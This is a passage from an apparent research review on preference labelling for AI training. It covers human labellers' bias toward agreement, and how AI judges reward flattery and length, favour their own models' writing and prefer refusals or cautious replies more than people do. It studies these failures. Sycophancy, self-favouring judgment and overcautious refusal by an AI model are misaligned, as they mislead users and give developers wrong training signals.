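This simple model predicted 71.3% of human choices on pairs it had not seen, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. No single feature had a large effect. With the others equal, the strongest raised a response's chance of being preferred from 50% to about 56%. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest features, though an authoritative tone had a larger effect in some versions of the analysis. Labellers also favoured truthful responses.

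Agreeing with a user is often correct, which weakens this analysis. GPT-4 had to pick the response that agreed better with the user's "preferences, biases, and beliefs", and that includes agreeing with a user who has the facts right.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to rate each response on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation, and to judge whether the user's claim was valid. The study covered Anthropic's crowd-worker data, votes from the public comparison site Chatbot Arena, and Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators in five countries. In Anthropic's data, labellers preferred the more agreeable response in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%. In the remaining pairs, the two responses were equally agreeable.

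| User's claim | Anthropic crowd workers | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral or interpersonal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and often largest where agreement is appropriate. This fits the preferences of Anthropic's crowd workers, who favoured agreement much more when the user had a valid factual point than when the user was wrong about a moral question. Part of what Sharma and colleagues measured in the same dataset was therefore probably reasonable behaviour. The conclusion fits Chatbot Arena much less well, where the largest gap in the table is for users who were in the wrong.

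One possible reason is that Arena's voters judge replies to their own messages. Someone who has just described a quarrel with a friend may not like being told that the friend had a point. Anthropic's workers were more detached, because they were choosing as if they were the user. The datasets also differ in many other ways, including the models and the topics, so this is only a guess.

Even where labellers reward flattery, they may not be the main source of a model's sycophancy. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) found in *Don't Blame The Preferences* that three open models showed at least 92% of their later sycophancy before preference training began.

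### Persuasive falsehoods

Sharma and colleagues also ran an experiment in which the right answer was known. They collected 266 common misconceptions, such as the beliefs that sound can travel through a vacuum and that the sun looks yellow from space. For each one, a model wrote a paragraph correcting a user who believed it. The same model, instructed to deceive, also wrote thousands of paragraphs arguing for the misconception, and a reward model was used to select the best one. Five crowd workers then chose between the correction and the selected argument for the misconception.

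The workers usually preferred the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder to recognise. The test was demanding because the falsehoods had been chosen over thousands of alternatives and the workers were not allowed to look anything up. The researchers set that rule to imitate people supervising answers beyond their own knowledge. The workers were judging replies to someone else's mistaken belief, so the experiment measured how easily a good argument misled them, without the influence of flattery. Sharma and colleagues warn that a few of the "misconceptions" may be true. A later section covers whether training teaches models to write this kind of persuasive text themselves.

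### Shortcuts under time pressure

Human labellers can judge tone faster than they can check facts. If two responses give advice to a new goldfish owner, a labeller can see at a glance which is friendlier. To notice that a response repeats the myth that goldfish have three-second memories, the labeller has to know about goldfish already or stop to search, and a labeller paid by the pair earns less by stopping.

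Workers who checked for errors in Hosking and colleagues' study hardly had time to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google, as the instructions required. They received £0.60 per pair of responses, and median earnings were above £13 an hour, so a typical pair took less than 2 minutes and 50 seconds. In that time, workers in the assertiveness experiment had to read the request, sometimes with a whole news article attached, read both responses, and answer seven yes-or-no questions about each.

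A labeller who doesn't check a response can still judge it by visible features such as length. Workers in the same study gave longer responses higher scores, up to the point where the responses became repetitive. This alone doesn't show that they were using length as a shortcut, because longer answers may also be more complete.

*Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) notes that people who cannot follow the syntax of code may also have to judge it by style. Hosking and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Kabir and others in which people preferred ChatGPT's answers to programming questions over human answers 39% of the time, although 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained errors. Kabir's team attributed this preference to the answers' wordy, chatty style. None of these studies varied how much time labellers had, so time pressure is a plausible cause, but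 the evidence for it is circumstantial.

### The labeller's state of mind

The same labeller may also judge differently under stress. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that people who label under sustained stress, for instance while reading conversations about abuse or self-harm, start to favour responses that immediately comfort the user and validate everything the user feels. This shift would be temporary, unlike the lack of a settled preference to begin with, which a later section discusses.

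Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that they have no direct evidence that this happens to preference labellers. The documented cases of psychological strain come mainly from content moderation, which has similar contractors and working conditions.

What they do show is that such an effect would not average out if it existed. Suppose stress affects 20% of labels and makes those labellers 15 percentage points likelier to choose the more comforting response. The overall preference then moves by

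0.20 × 0.15 = 0.03

Suppose drift affects 20% of labels and makes labellers 15 percentage points more likely to favour the comforting response. These figures are illustrations, and nobody knows the real values. If the pair would otherwise have split evenly, 53% of labels now favour the comforting response, and a reward model that fits them exactly scores it 0.12 higher than the alternative. Collecting ten times as many labels under the same conditions would leave the bias at 3 points. Checking whether labellers agree with one another would not reveal the bias if colleagues on the same shift all drift together.

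The rest of the paper proposes giving models 200 prompts, some about grief or loneliness and others neutral, and measuring how quickly and strongly the replies validate the user. A planned pilot would compare three successive versions of the open model Tülu 3. The pilot can show whether the measurements are reliable, but not whether stressed labellers affected the models' replies, especially because GPT-4o supplied preference ratings for Tülu 3.

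A direct test would track whether individual labellers' choices change as a session goes on or as they see more distressing material. It would also detect ordinary fatigue. The test requires records of who labelled what and when, which companies rarely release.

### Experts on questions with known answers

The disagreements between experts and crowd workers don't show which group is more accurate, but Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) measured accuracy directly in *DeepFact*. They recruited doctoral-level specialists in fields such as control theory, environmental engineering and public health, each with at least one first-author, peer-reviewed publication in their field. The specialists proposed research questions, AI systems wrote long reports answering them, and each specialist chose the three reports they felt most confident checking.

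A quarter of the claims the specialists checked were hidden tests. To make a false claim, the researchers altered a sentence from a real report, for example by reversing cause and effect or dropping a qualification. For true claims, they chose narrow statements and confirmed them against the cited source. The specialists knew that there were hidden tests and that full pay depended on passing them.

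The specialists labelled 60.8% of the test claims correctly. Four in five claims were false, so even if the specialists misjudged every true claim, they must also have mislabelled at least 24% of the false ones. This is a surprisingly poor result for people working in their own fields, but the conditions were hard. Each report supplied 40 claims, and the researchers say a single claim can take hours to verify properly. The specialists also had to judge individual claims, whereas an expert choosing between two responses might need to catch only the worst mistake.

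Applying the 60.8% figure to clinicians would be a mistake, because the closest named field to medicine is public health, and a public-health researcher checking a literature review is doing a different task from a doctor judging advice to a patient.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which used both people and language models to label preference data, considers the models more reliable than its human annotators on mathematics and code. It notes that an annotator may not be an expert in every kind of problem. For example, someone who can check an algebra proof may be unable to judge an answer in statistics, and a general dataset contains both.

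### How far better conditions help

Much of this evidence comes from crowd workers who were in a hurry and sometimes could not look things up. A company could pay for more time, search tools, specialists and better questions. Each probably improves the labels, but the gains vary a lot.

Access to a search engine would have settled many of the misconceptions in Sharma and colleagues' experiment. But Hosking and colleagues' workers were instructed to search, and they still reported far fewer factual errors than the researchers found. Search is unlikely to help much unless workers are paid for the time it takes.

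Asking labellers about specific faults changes how they judge the whole response. In Hosking and colleagues' first experiment, one group of workers marked errors from a list and also gave an overall score. For almost every error type, their scores tracked the errors more closely than those of a group that had never seen the list. A checklist can therefore make a factual error count for more once a labeller has found it. It does less to help labellers find the error, since workers who were asked directly about factual errors still missed many of them.

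In *DxHF*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) built an interface that splits each response into short claims, fades the less relevant ones and links similar claims across the two responses. In a test with 160 crowd workers, accuracy rose by about 5%, or 6.4% when people were unsure, but each comparison took 18 seconds longer. Accuracy was measured against the existing labels in Anthropic's crowd-worker dataset, so the interface made people agree more with earlier crowd workers, who may have been wrong. It is also a poor fit for judging tone or style, which readers have to take in as a whole.

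Specialist knowledge matters less when a careful reader can find the answer in the text. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) measured agreement, but not accuracy, among subject experts, crowd workers, language models and the study's own authors, who acted as attentive non-experts, when sorting texts into categories. On texts where the language models mostly agreed, experts agreed with one another 93% of the time, and agreement between the authors and the models was similarly high. On the contested texts, agreement fell substantially for the experts too.

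Labelling mathematics carefully can take a lot of time and review. For *Hard2Verify* (2025), annotators who mostly had advanced degrees in mathematics checked AI-written solutions line by line, with the official solutions beside them. Each annotation then went through three rounds of review, and the work took more than 500 hours. *MathDebugger* (2025) had 30 screened graduate students solve each problem before judging it, sent every label to two reviewers, and discarded the work of anyone whose accuracy fell below 90%. This took two months and cost about $50,000. The 90% is a threshold for keeping labels, not an estimate of how accurate mathematically trained people are in general.

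The largest measured improvement came from changing the task. In the later rounds of *DeepFact*, Huang and colleagues had specialists settle disagreements over existing labels instead of judging claims from scratch. An AI system checked the labels and had to give evidence wherever it disagreed, and the specialist then decided which side had the better case. After four rounds, accuracy on the hidden claims had risen from 60.8% to 90.9%. Some of that gain came from the AI systems improving between rounds, so the result supports having people and models work together more than it supports giving people better conditions.

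None of these measures deals directly with the preference for agreement. An Arena voter who wants to hear that they were right in a quarrel has no fact to look up. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend recruiting more representative annotators and rebalancing the data so that it doesn't reward agreement when the user needs correcting. They did not train a model on rebalanced data, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

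## What do AI labellers get wrong?

AI judges often reward flattery, length and formatting more than people do, and they favour their own text and that of related models. Older judges also chose the wrong answer on about a third of hard problems with checkable answers, though the best models of 2026 get more than nine in ten right. Most of the other evidence compares AI labels with human ones, so errors in the human labels affect it too.

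### Changing one feature at a time

A judge that prefers the longer of two responses may be rewarding the length itself or the extra information. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) separates the two by using pairs of responses that differ in one feature and as little else as possible. It tests length, structure (mostly the use of lists), jargon, sycophancy, and vagueness (mentioning many points without explaining any).

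For each feature, GPT-4o answered 100 questions and then rewrote its answers to exaggerate the feature. In one example, a plain sentence about the benefits of exercise became a gushing reply that opens "You're absolutely right to ask about exercise!" Rewriting can also accidentally change other qualities, such as how polished the text sounds. To cancel this out, GPT-4o rewrote the exaggerated version again to remove the feature, and the researchers compared the two rewrites.

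Three people judged each pair, and their majority vote became the human label. The researchers calculated two figures for each model. Skew is the share of pairs on which the model prefers the exaggerated version, and miscalibration is the share on which its choice differs from the human majority. Suppose people choose the flattering version in 50 of 100 pairs and a model chooses it in 80. The model's skew is 80%, and its miscalibration is between 30% and 70%, depending on how many of the people's 50 flattering choices it shares.

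The study tested four reward models and three AI judges (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro). The reward models had between 2 and 27 billion parameters and were all trained on Skywork, a public collection of preference labels. The study's best-known result, that models conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases, is the average for the reward models.

The reward models chose the padded answer in 60.1% of pairs, while people chose it in 33.7%. For jargon, the figures were 47.5% and 20.9%. Miscalibration was above 50% for both jargon and vagueness, meaning the reward models disagreed with the human majority more often than they agreed. The gap was much smaller for structure, with both reward models and people choosing the more structured answer about 90% of the time.

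The prompted AI judges differed most from people over length and vagueness. They also chose the sycophantic response in about 75–85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people. Only the prompted judges showed this bias, as the reward models chose the sycophantic response slightly less often than people did.

The human labels in this experiment are less reliable than they appear from the percentages. Bharadwaj and colleagues measured agreement among the three labellers by counting a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two-thirds. Three people choosing at random would average 75% on this measure, and the labellers averaged 74.1% for sycophancy and 71.9% for length. Much of the miscalibration on those two features may therefore reflect disagreement among people, and a second panel might have disagreed with the first almost as often. Agreement was highest for vagueness, at 85.7%, but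 those labellers were three of the researchers, who knew what they were testing.

The difference in skew over flattery is more convincing because it doesn't depend on which pairs people chose. Unlike the judges, people as a group were indifferent to flattery. But the human figure might be higher among real users. The crowd workers were reading replies to invented opinions, such as that modern art is lazy, and had nothing at stake. The Chatbot Arena voters described earlier were judging replies to their own messages, and they did favour agreement.

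Newer models have since replaced all three judges, but some evidence suggests the problem remains. In the *EUDAIMONIA* study, the 2026 judges agreed with people's verdicts on flattery much less often than people agreed with each other's. However, that test measured whether judges could recognise flattery, and a judge that recognises it perfectly could still prefer it.

### Tracing the bias and training it away

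Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from the reward models' training data to find the source of the models' preferences. When only one response was structured, it was labelled as better 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, it was labelled as better 54.4% of the time. On the rewritten pairs, the correlation between each feature's presence and the response chosen averaged −0.12 for people and +0.36 for the reward models, where 0 means no relationship. The researchers conclude that reward models turn slight imbalances in the data into strong preferences.

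The figures for jargon and structure only weakly support this conclusion. The reward models chose jargon in 47.5% of the test pairs, less often than it was preferred in the training labels. They disagreed with the people in the test because those people disliked jargon much more than the training labels suggested. In ordinary data, a more technical answer may also be more expert, but the rewritten pairs add technical words without adding expertise. The models preferred structure more strongly than the training data did, but about as much as the people in the test.

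The researchers then tried to correct the reward models with counter-examples. They took training pairs in which neither response had a given feature, such as jargon, and used GPT-4o to add it to the losing response. They kept the original winner, so the new pairs trained the models not to prefer a worse response because it had the feature. They made 500 to 1,000 such pairs per feature and trained the reward models further on them. Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between the models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 to 10 percentage points.

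The table gives the changes in percentage points, with the 95% confidence interval for miscalibration in brackets.

| Feature | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |

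Only vagueness and jargon clearly improved. For sycophancy and structure, the reward models already chose the exaggerated version no more often than people did, so there was no excess to correct. The counter-examples pushed them below the human rate, and miscalibration rose slightly, though by less than the margin of error. Researchers therefore need to measure the bias before using the method. The models' scores on RewardBench, a general test of whether a model prefers the better of two responses, hardly changed. The experiment did not include the three AI judges, whose preference for flattery was the larger problem.

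### Finding differences without a list

A test of five features can only find biases that someone already suspects. Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, used a program to find the features instead. They first converted each response in a pair into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. They then subtracted one embedding from the other to get a numerical description of how the two responses differ.

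The researchers then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, to reconstruct each difference from a few features in a fixed set, in this case about four out of 32. Because the network uses so few at a time, each feature tends to represent something recognisable, such as whether a response refuses the request. GPT-5.1 proposed a description of each feature after reading the five pairs in which it was strongest, and a smaller model checked the description against 100 other pairs. Eighteen of the 32 features passed this check.

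GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash judged 27,734 pairs of responses from Chatbot Arena and two other collections of human preferences. None of the questions had a single correct answer. Each model agreed with the human label about 70% of the time and with the other two models about 82% of the time. The researchers estimated how much each feature of a response changed its chance of winning, holding the difference in length constant.

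All three judges favoured responses that stressed concrete structures, traditions and measurable processes, while people tended to prefer flexibility and accepting uncertainty. Both people and judges marked down responses that framed a situation in terms of personal growth and resilience rather than emotions or empathy, but the judges did so by at least seven percentage points more.

The judges were also more favourable to refusals than people were. Fulfilling a harmful or inappropriate request helped a response about six points less with GPT-5.1 and Claude than with people. Claude was also about four points less favourable than people to responses that answered merely sensitive requests, while the other two judges were close to the human figure. Claude was the only judge to mark a response down for expressing a personal view without a disclaimer about being an AI. Probably not all of these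 differences are judge errors, because developers train these models to refuse harmful requests, and a person who rewards a chatbot for fulfilling one may be giving the worse label.

These features explain only a modest part of the judges' behaviour. When Wedgwood and colleagues used them to predict a judge's choices, the predictions scored between 0.61 and 0.66, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A network trained directly to imitate the judges scored between 0.81 and 0.84, but almost none of what it had learned could be put into words.

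### Agreement below chance

Wedgwood and colleagues also had GPT-5.1 judge 10,418 pairs of Reddit comments from two forums, one for academics and one for people seeking legal advice. The human labels come from readers' votes, with the higher-scoring comment in each pair counted as preferred.

GPT-5.1's preferences seemed to differ greatly from those of Reddit's readers. In the legal forum, readers apparently preferred replies that pointed to outside resources or encouraged people to call the police, file lawsuits or install surveillance equipment. GPT-5.1 preferred replies that clarified the facts or explained formal procedures. On two of these features, its preference differed from the readers' by about 16 percentage points. In the academic forum, readers apparently preferred short, informal comments, while GPT-5.1 preferred long, formal ones.

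GPT-5.1 agreed with the votes on only about 30% of pairs, whereas random choices would have agreed on about 50%. Bad luck cannot explain this gap over so many pairs, and neither can an inability to tell which comment was better, since that would also give about 50%. GPT-5.1 tended to choose the comment that voters had rated lower.

GPT-5.1 may dislike whatever Reddit readers like, but a more mundane explanation is that the labels were reversed. The dataset records a preference as 1 if the first comment won and 0 if the second did. Programmers often number two items 0 and 1, so anyone who took the label as the number of the winning comment would reverse every label. True agreement would then be about 70%, the same as on the general data. A reversal would also explain why Reddit readers appeared to reward automated replies and penalise detailed advice, which would otherwise be surprising. There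 is no direct proof of such a mistake, but Wedgwood and colleagues do not explain the low agreement.

Other results make 30% look doubtful. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran 21 judges on a closely related set of Reddit comments and found an average agreement of 58%. Kimi-K3, the best of their judges across all datasets, reached 59.6%. These figures are closer to 70% than to 30%, though not very near either, and the two forums could differ from Reddit as a whole.

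Even with the labels the right way round, votes would be a poor test of legal advice. They record what readers liked, which may be a joke or a call to fight back, and most readers cannot tell whether the law is right. Lawyers would need to judge the same pairs to establish whether GPT-5.1's caution is a fault. Until someone rechecks the labels, these results shouldn't count as evidence that AI is bad at judging legal advice.

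### A taste for length, structure and formality

People and an AI judge are easier to compare when they have labelled the same pairs. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) compares them using MultiPref, the dataset that Jha used to compare experts with crowd workers, which also contains labels from GPT-4 Turbo. Gemini 2.5 Flash identified which response in each pair was longer, more formal and so on, and the researchers measured how closely each labeller's choices followed these traits.

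Their strength measure is Cohen's kappa multiplied by the share of pairs in which one response shows more of the trait. A positive value means the labeller tends to prefer the trait, and a negative value means the opposite. The ranges in the table come from two separate sets of labels for each human group.

| The response... | Experts | Crowd workers | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| is longer | 0.30 to 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
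| has more structure | 0.22 to 0.23 | 0.25 to 0.26 | 0.29 |
| uses more bold and italics | 0.15 to 0.16 | 0.16 to 0.17 | 0.21 |
| is more formal | 0.10 to 0.11 | 0.12 to 0.13 | 0.17 |
| is more concise | −0.27 to −0.26 | −0.32 to −0.31 | −0.32 |

All the labellers have the same preferences, but these are weakest in experts and generally strongest in GPT-4 Turbo. Findeis and colleagues suggest that the AI judge follows simpler rules than crowd workers, who follow simpler rules than experts.

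Random error could produce much of the same pattern. A labeller who sometimes chooses at random will appear to have weaker preferences of every kind, and MultiPref's experts often disagreed with each other. If the experts shared GPT-4 Turbo's preferences exactly but chose at random on a fifth of the pairs, their measured preference would be 0.30 for length and 0.23 for structure, almost exactly the figures in the table. For formality it would be 0.14, well above the experts' actual figure. GPT-4 Turbo's preference for formal language is therefore the best evidence here of a real difference in taste. Its preference for length was barely distinguishable from that of the crowd workers.

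It is less clear whether newer judges still reward length. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges, including several from early 2026, on MT-Bench and found a correlation below 0.011 between the difference in length and the verdict. They conclude that the bias has become small, though they used only one prompt. The correlation seems suspiciously low, because the people who labelled MultiPref clearly favoured longer responses, and a judge that agrees with people more than 80% of the time would normally pick up some of that preference. None of the 21 did, including small and old models such as GPT-4o mini.

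Cao and colleagues also tested 21 judges on pairs from a dataset called RM-Bench, in which the better response is always plain and the worse one is usually longer and more heavily formatted. The judges chose the better response 65% of the time on average. Kimi-K3, a strong recent judge, scored 83.6%, so it still chose the worse response about one time in six. Mistral Small 24B scored only 29.7%. A judge that failed to notice what was wrong with the worse response would score about 50%, so the formatting must have biased it toward the worse response. These are the hardest pairs in RM-Bench, and ordinary data would mislead judges less often.

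### The same features, different priorities

An AI judge might prefer a wordy answer because it doesn't detect the wordiness, or because it detects it but doesn't penalise it. Cao and colleagues tested these explanations on 50,013 pairs of responses. They asked their judges which response was better and which had more of each of 87 qualities, such as clarity, humour or detail.

When two judges chose different winners, they still agreed about the individual qualities 85.9% of the time on average. This figure excludes comparisons where either judge changed its answer when the order of the responses changed, as well as two small models that chose mostly by position. Agreement was weaker on some important qualities. For example, judges that chose different winners agreed on which response was more factually accurate only 64% of the time, not very far above chance.

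A smaller test compared the judges with seven people on 23 pairs, nearly all chosen because the judges had disagreed about them. The majority of people and the majority of judges gave the same answer on 54 of 55 questions about individual qualities, but they chose the same overall winner in only 13 of the 22 pairs where the people had a majority.

One of these pairs answers a question about caring for yourself after having a tooth out. The first response suggests flossing and keeping the mouth from drying out, while the second only suggests seeing a doctor or nurse. Both groups recognised that the first was more specific and the second more cautious, but people preferred the first by four votes to two, and the judges preferred the second by 13 to eight. In another pair, about home workouts, six of the seven people chose a list of exercises over a suggestion to consult a doctor and a trainer,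 while the judges split almost evenly.

Both examples fit the preference for refusals that Wedgwood and colleagues found, although 23 hand-picked pairs cannot show how common it is. This difference is also hard to call an error, because nobody in the study checked whether the dental advice was sound, and if it was bad, the judges made the better choice.

Cao and colleagues then kept each judge's answers about the 87 qualities but fitted the weight of each quality to the labels in each dataset. Average agreement with the labels rose from 66.5% to 72.0%. The gain was 4 points without RM-Bench, where preferring the plainer response is enough for a nearly perfect score. Some of the disagreement between judges and labels therefore comes from weighing the same qualities differently. On JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct, the same procedure cut Kimi-K3's accuracy from 93.5% to 80.5%,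 so adding up general qualities works less well there than working out the answer.

### Preference for their own writing

GPT-5.1 chose responses from OpenAI models 12 percentage points more often than people did in Wedgwood and colleagues' general data. Some of this gap may come from shared habits, such as how the models handle harmful requests. A judge that handles refusals as OpenAI's models do will tend to choose their responses, even if it can't identify which model wrote them. The feature for fulfilling or refusing harmful requests was active in about a quarter of the cases where GPT-5.1 chose the OpenAI response and people did not.

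Self-preference is hard to measure because a model's own answers may be better. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a strong model judging its own answers against those of a much weaker model could correctly prefer its own every time, and that early studies often counted this as bias. A fair test needs an independent measure of answer quality.

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models answered medical questions, and each then ranked all eight answers. On average, a judge placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did. All eight models favoured their own answers, including two Qwen models whose answers usually finished last. Answer quality and order did not explain the effect, which occurred even when judges were not told which model wrote each answer. The other judges are an imperfect reference because they may share faults, but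 it is hard to see how shared faults would make every model rate itself too highly.

AI judges may favour their own outputs simply because the text is familiar, which researchers measure by how predictable it is to the judge. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared a judge's own outputs with about equally predictable outputs from other models, using a ratio that is above 1 when the judge favours itself. Among the most predictable texts, the ratio was 1.48 on programming problems but only 1.03 on health questions. On programming problems, it rose to 1.88 for outputs that the judge correctly recognised as its own. Familiarity therefore doesn't fully explain self-preference, at least for code. Recognition may play a part, though outputs that are easy to recognise probably also have more of the qualities the judge favours.

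AI judges' preference for their own text can extend to text from related models. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested judges that can read images as well as text. All of them favoured their own text, and in nine of 12 combinations of different Qwen models, the judge also favoured the other model's text.

The effect of this bias on training depends on where the responses come from. In Constitutional AI, the same model wrote both responses in each pair, so the judge could not favour one model over another. The risk is greater in public datasets that mix responses from many models, because an AI judge can favour the style of its own model family.

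### Right and wrong answers

When a question has a correct answer, AI labels can be checked against that answer instead of human preferences. The table compares Norman and colleagues' results on JudgeBench's hard problems with the same judges' agreement with human preferences on MT-Bench. Both columns exclude ties.

| AI judge | Released | Agreement with people, MT-Bench | Accuracy, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
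| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 83.2% | 66.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 83.0% | 75.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 83.6% | 81.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 84.8% | 95.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 84.9% | 96.4% |

GPT-4o chose the wrong answer a third of the time, in a test where guessing would be wrong half the time. A developer who used it to label difficult mathematics would have collected many wrong labels. Gemini 3.1 Pro was wrong on fewer than 4% of the pairs. The test may understate the accuracy of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, because Norman and colleagues switched off the models' built-in reasoning to keep the comparison even. Open-weight models have also improved, and Qwen3.6-27B scored 90.9% in Cao and colleagues' tests.

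Between GPT-4o and Gemini 3.1 Pro, judges became about nine times less likely to choose a wrong answer, but their agreement with people on MT-Bench rose by less than two points. The remaining disagreements must have some other cause, such as random error in the human labels or a real difference in taste.

Some of the judges' remaining errors may be mistakes in the official labels. Li and colleagues tested the newer GPT-6 Astra and a second judge, and found that both contradicted the official label on 15 of 350 JudgeBench pairs and 14 of 400 RewardBench pairs. The human recheck of disputed items raised GPT-6's lead over the second judge on two of the three test sets, by 1.7 and 3.3 percentage points.

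AI judges that score highly on problems with a definite solution do not score as highly on every checkable task. Cao and colleagues also used IF-RewardBench, which tests whether a judge can tell which response follows the instructions better. Kimi-K3 scored highest, at 73.8%, and the average across all 21 judges was 54.7%. A judge can miss that a long response breaks a simple instruction, such as a word limit or a ban on a phrase.

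Strong AI judges tend to make the same mistakes, so taking a vote among several of them helps less than it would if their errors were independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured how often judges erred on the same RewardBench pairs. Leading models from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42, slightly higher than the 0.40 between Google's Gemini models. As a result, six leading judges provided about as much evidence as two independent ones. Adding five open-weight judges raised the equivalent number of independent judges to almost four, because leading and open-weight judges tended to make different mistakes. However, the larger group's majority vote was not always more accurate.

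The study does not establish why the leading models err on the same pairs. They may have learned from similar data, but wrong labels could also contribute. When a label is wrong, every judge that picks the right answer is marked wrong, so the most accurate judges appear to share an error. Rechecking the labels on pairs that all the leading models got "wrong" would help distinguish these explanations.

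## How much of the disagreement is error at all?

Mistakes probably explain only a minority of the disagreements over preference labels. When researchers examined pairs on which people had clearly disagreed, they found that an error in a response was one cause in 14% of cases in one dataset and 24% in another. Disagreements over length were more common, and in those cases neither labeller has to be wrong.

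### Four kinds of disagreement

Some labels are plain mistakes. PRISM is a dataset in which people score chatbot replies out of 100. One person gave 91 to a reply that only repeated the prompt word for word, and another time gave the same reply 50. This person probably gave at least one of those scores without reading the reply.

Other disagreements come from taste or values. For example, someone asks whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One response discusses factors to consider in 356 words, and the other says in 53 words that it depends on the person. Two careful readers can prefer different responses, and no fact would settle which is better.

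Labellers may also read the question differently. One response to the request "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (a database program) describes itself as robust and scalable, while the other prints the program's command prompt and waits for input. Both readings are reasonable. The labelling instructions can be just as ambiguous, since "helpful" may mean informative to one person and emotionally supportive to another.

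Finally, the label may not reflect any preference. Another person in PRISM scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the message "Hello" three times, as 10, 50 and 100.

A developer would want to correct mistakes, keep differences of taste, clarify ambiguous questions and perhaps discard labels that reflect no real preference, but the dataset records all four in the same way.

### What people disagree about

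*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined the individual votes behind MultiPref, which has four per pair, and HelpSteer2, another public dataset. In HelpSteer2, three to five people scored each response from 1 to 5, and the difference between the scores served as the preference. The paper counted a pair as contested if people disagreed about which response was better and at least one of them felt strongly. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs were contested, compared with 24% in HelpSteer2.

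They read 100 contested pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes of disagreement. Three of the researchers then independently assigned causes to 50 new pairs from each dataset. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2, where a match required the whole set of causes to be the same. The shares below add up to more than 100% because a pair can have several causes.

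| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Layout, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| A request with several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical difficulty | 10% | 10% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusing or complying | 5% | 4% |
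| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

The researchers inferred these causes themselves, and almost any two responses differ in length or layout. To show that length caused 38% of the disagreements, they would need to know how often similar differences occur in pairs on which everyone agreed. The error figures are probably too low, because they include only errors that the researchers recognised, and people miss many factual errors. But even if the researchers caught only half, errors would play a part in less than half of contested pairs (28% in MultiPref and 48% in HelpSteer2).

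### How reward models and AI judges treat contested pairs

A reward model that could detect contested pairs would give similar scores to the two responses in each. Zhang and colleagues tested whether a small score difference could tell a contested pair from an agreed one. It did so 44–49% of the time for their Bradley–Terry reward models and 40% for Nvidia's much larger Nemotron reward model, compared with 50% for guessing. Nemotron's scores therefore tended to differ more within contested pairs than within agreed ones.

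Training on every individual vote instead of the majority verdict did not help. In principle it should have, because a Bradley–Terry model that fits a 60–40 vote gives the two responses similar scores. But for a new pair, the model has to predict from the text alone that people will disagree, and features such as length probably push the scores apart whether or not people agree on the better response.

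Zhang and colleagues then built reward models that predict both an average score and a spread for each response. The models count a difference of less than 0.5 in either direction as a tie. Suppose response A's average is 0.5 higher than B's. If the difference has a standard deviation of 1, the model predicts that 50% of people will choose A, 34% will call a tie and 16% will choose B. If the standard deviation is 2, half still choose A, but 31% choose B. These models picked out the contested pair 62% of the time in MultiPref and 58% in HelpSteer2, and they predicted individual votes as accurately as before. A related model that predicts the whole range of scores reached 65% on HelpSteer2. Contested pairs are therefore only slightly recognisable from their text, at least to models of this size.

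AI judges also tended to pick a winner when people disagreed about which response was better. With a standard judging prompt that allows ties, an AI judge named a winner on 74% of contested MultiPref pairs, about as often as on pairs where people agreed (73%). It named a winner on only 43% of the pairs that most people called a tie, so it could often tell when two responses were about equally good.

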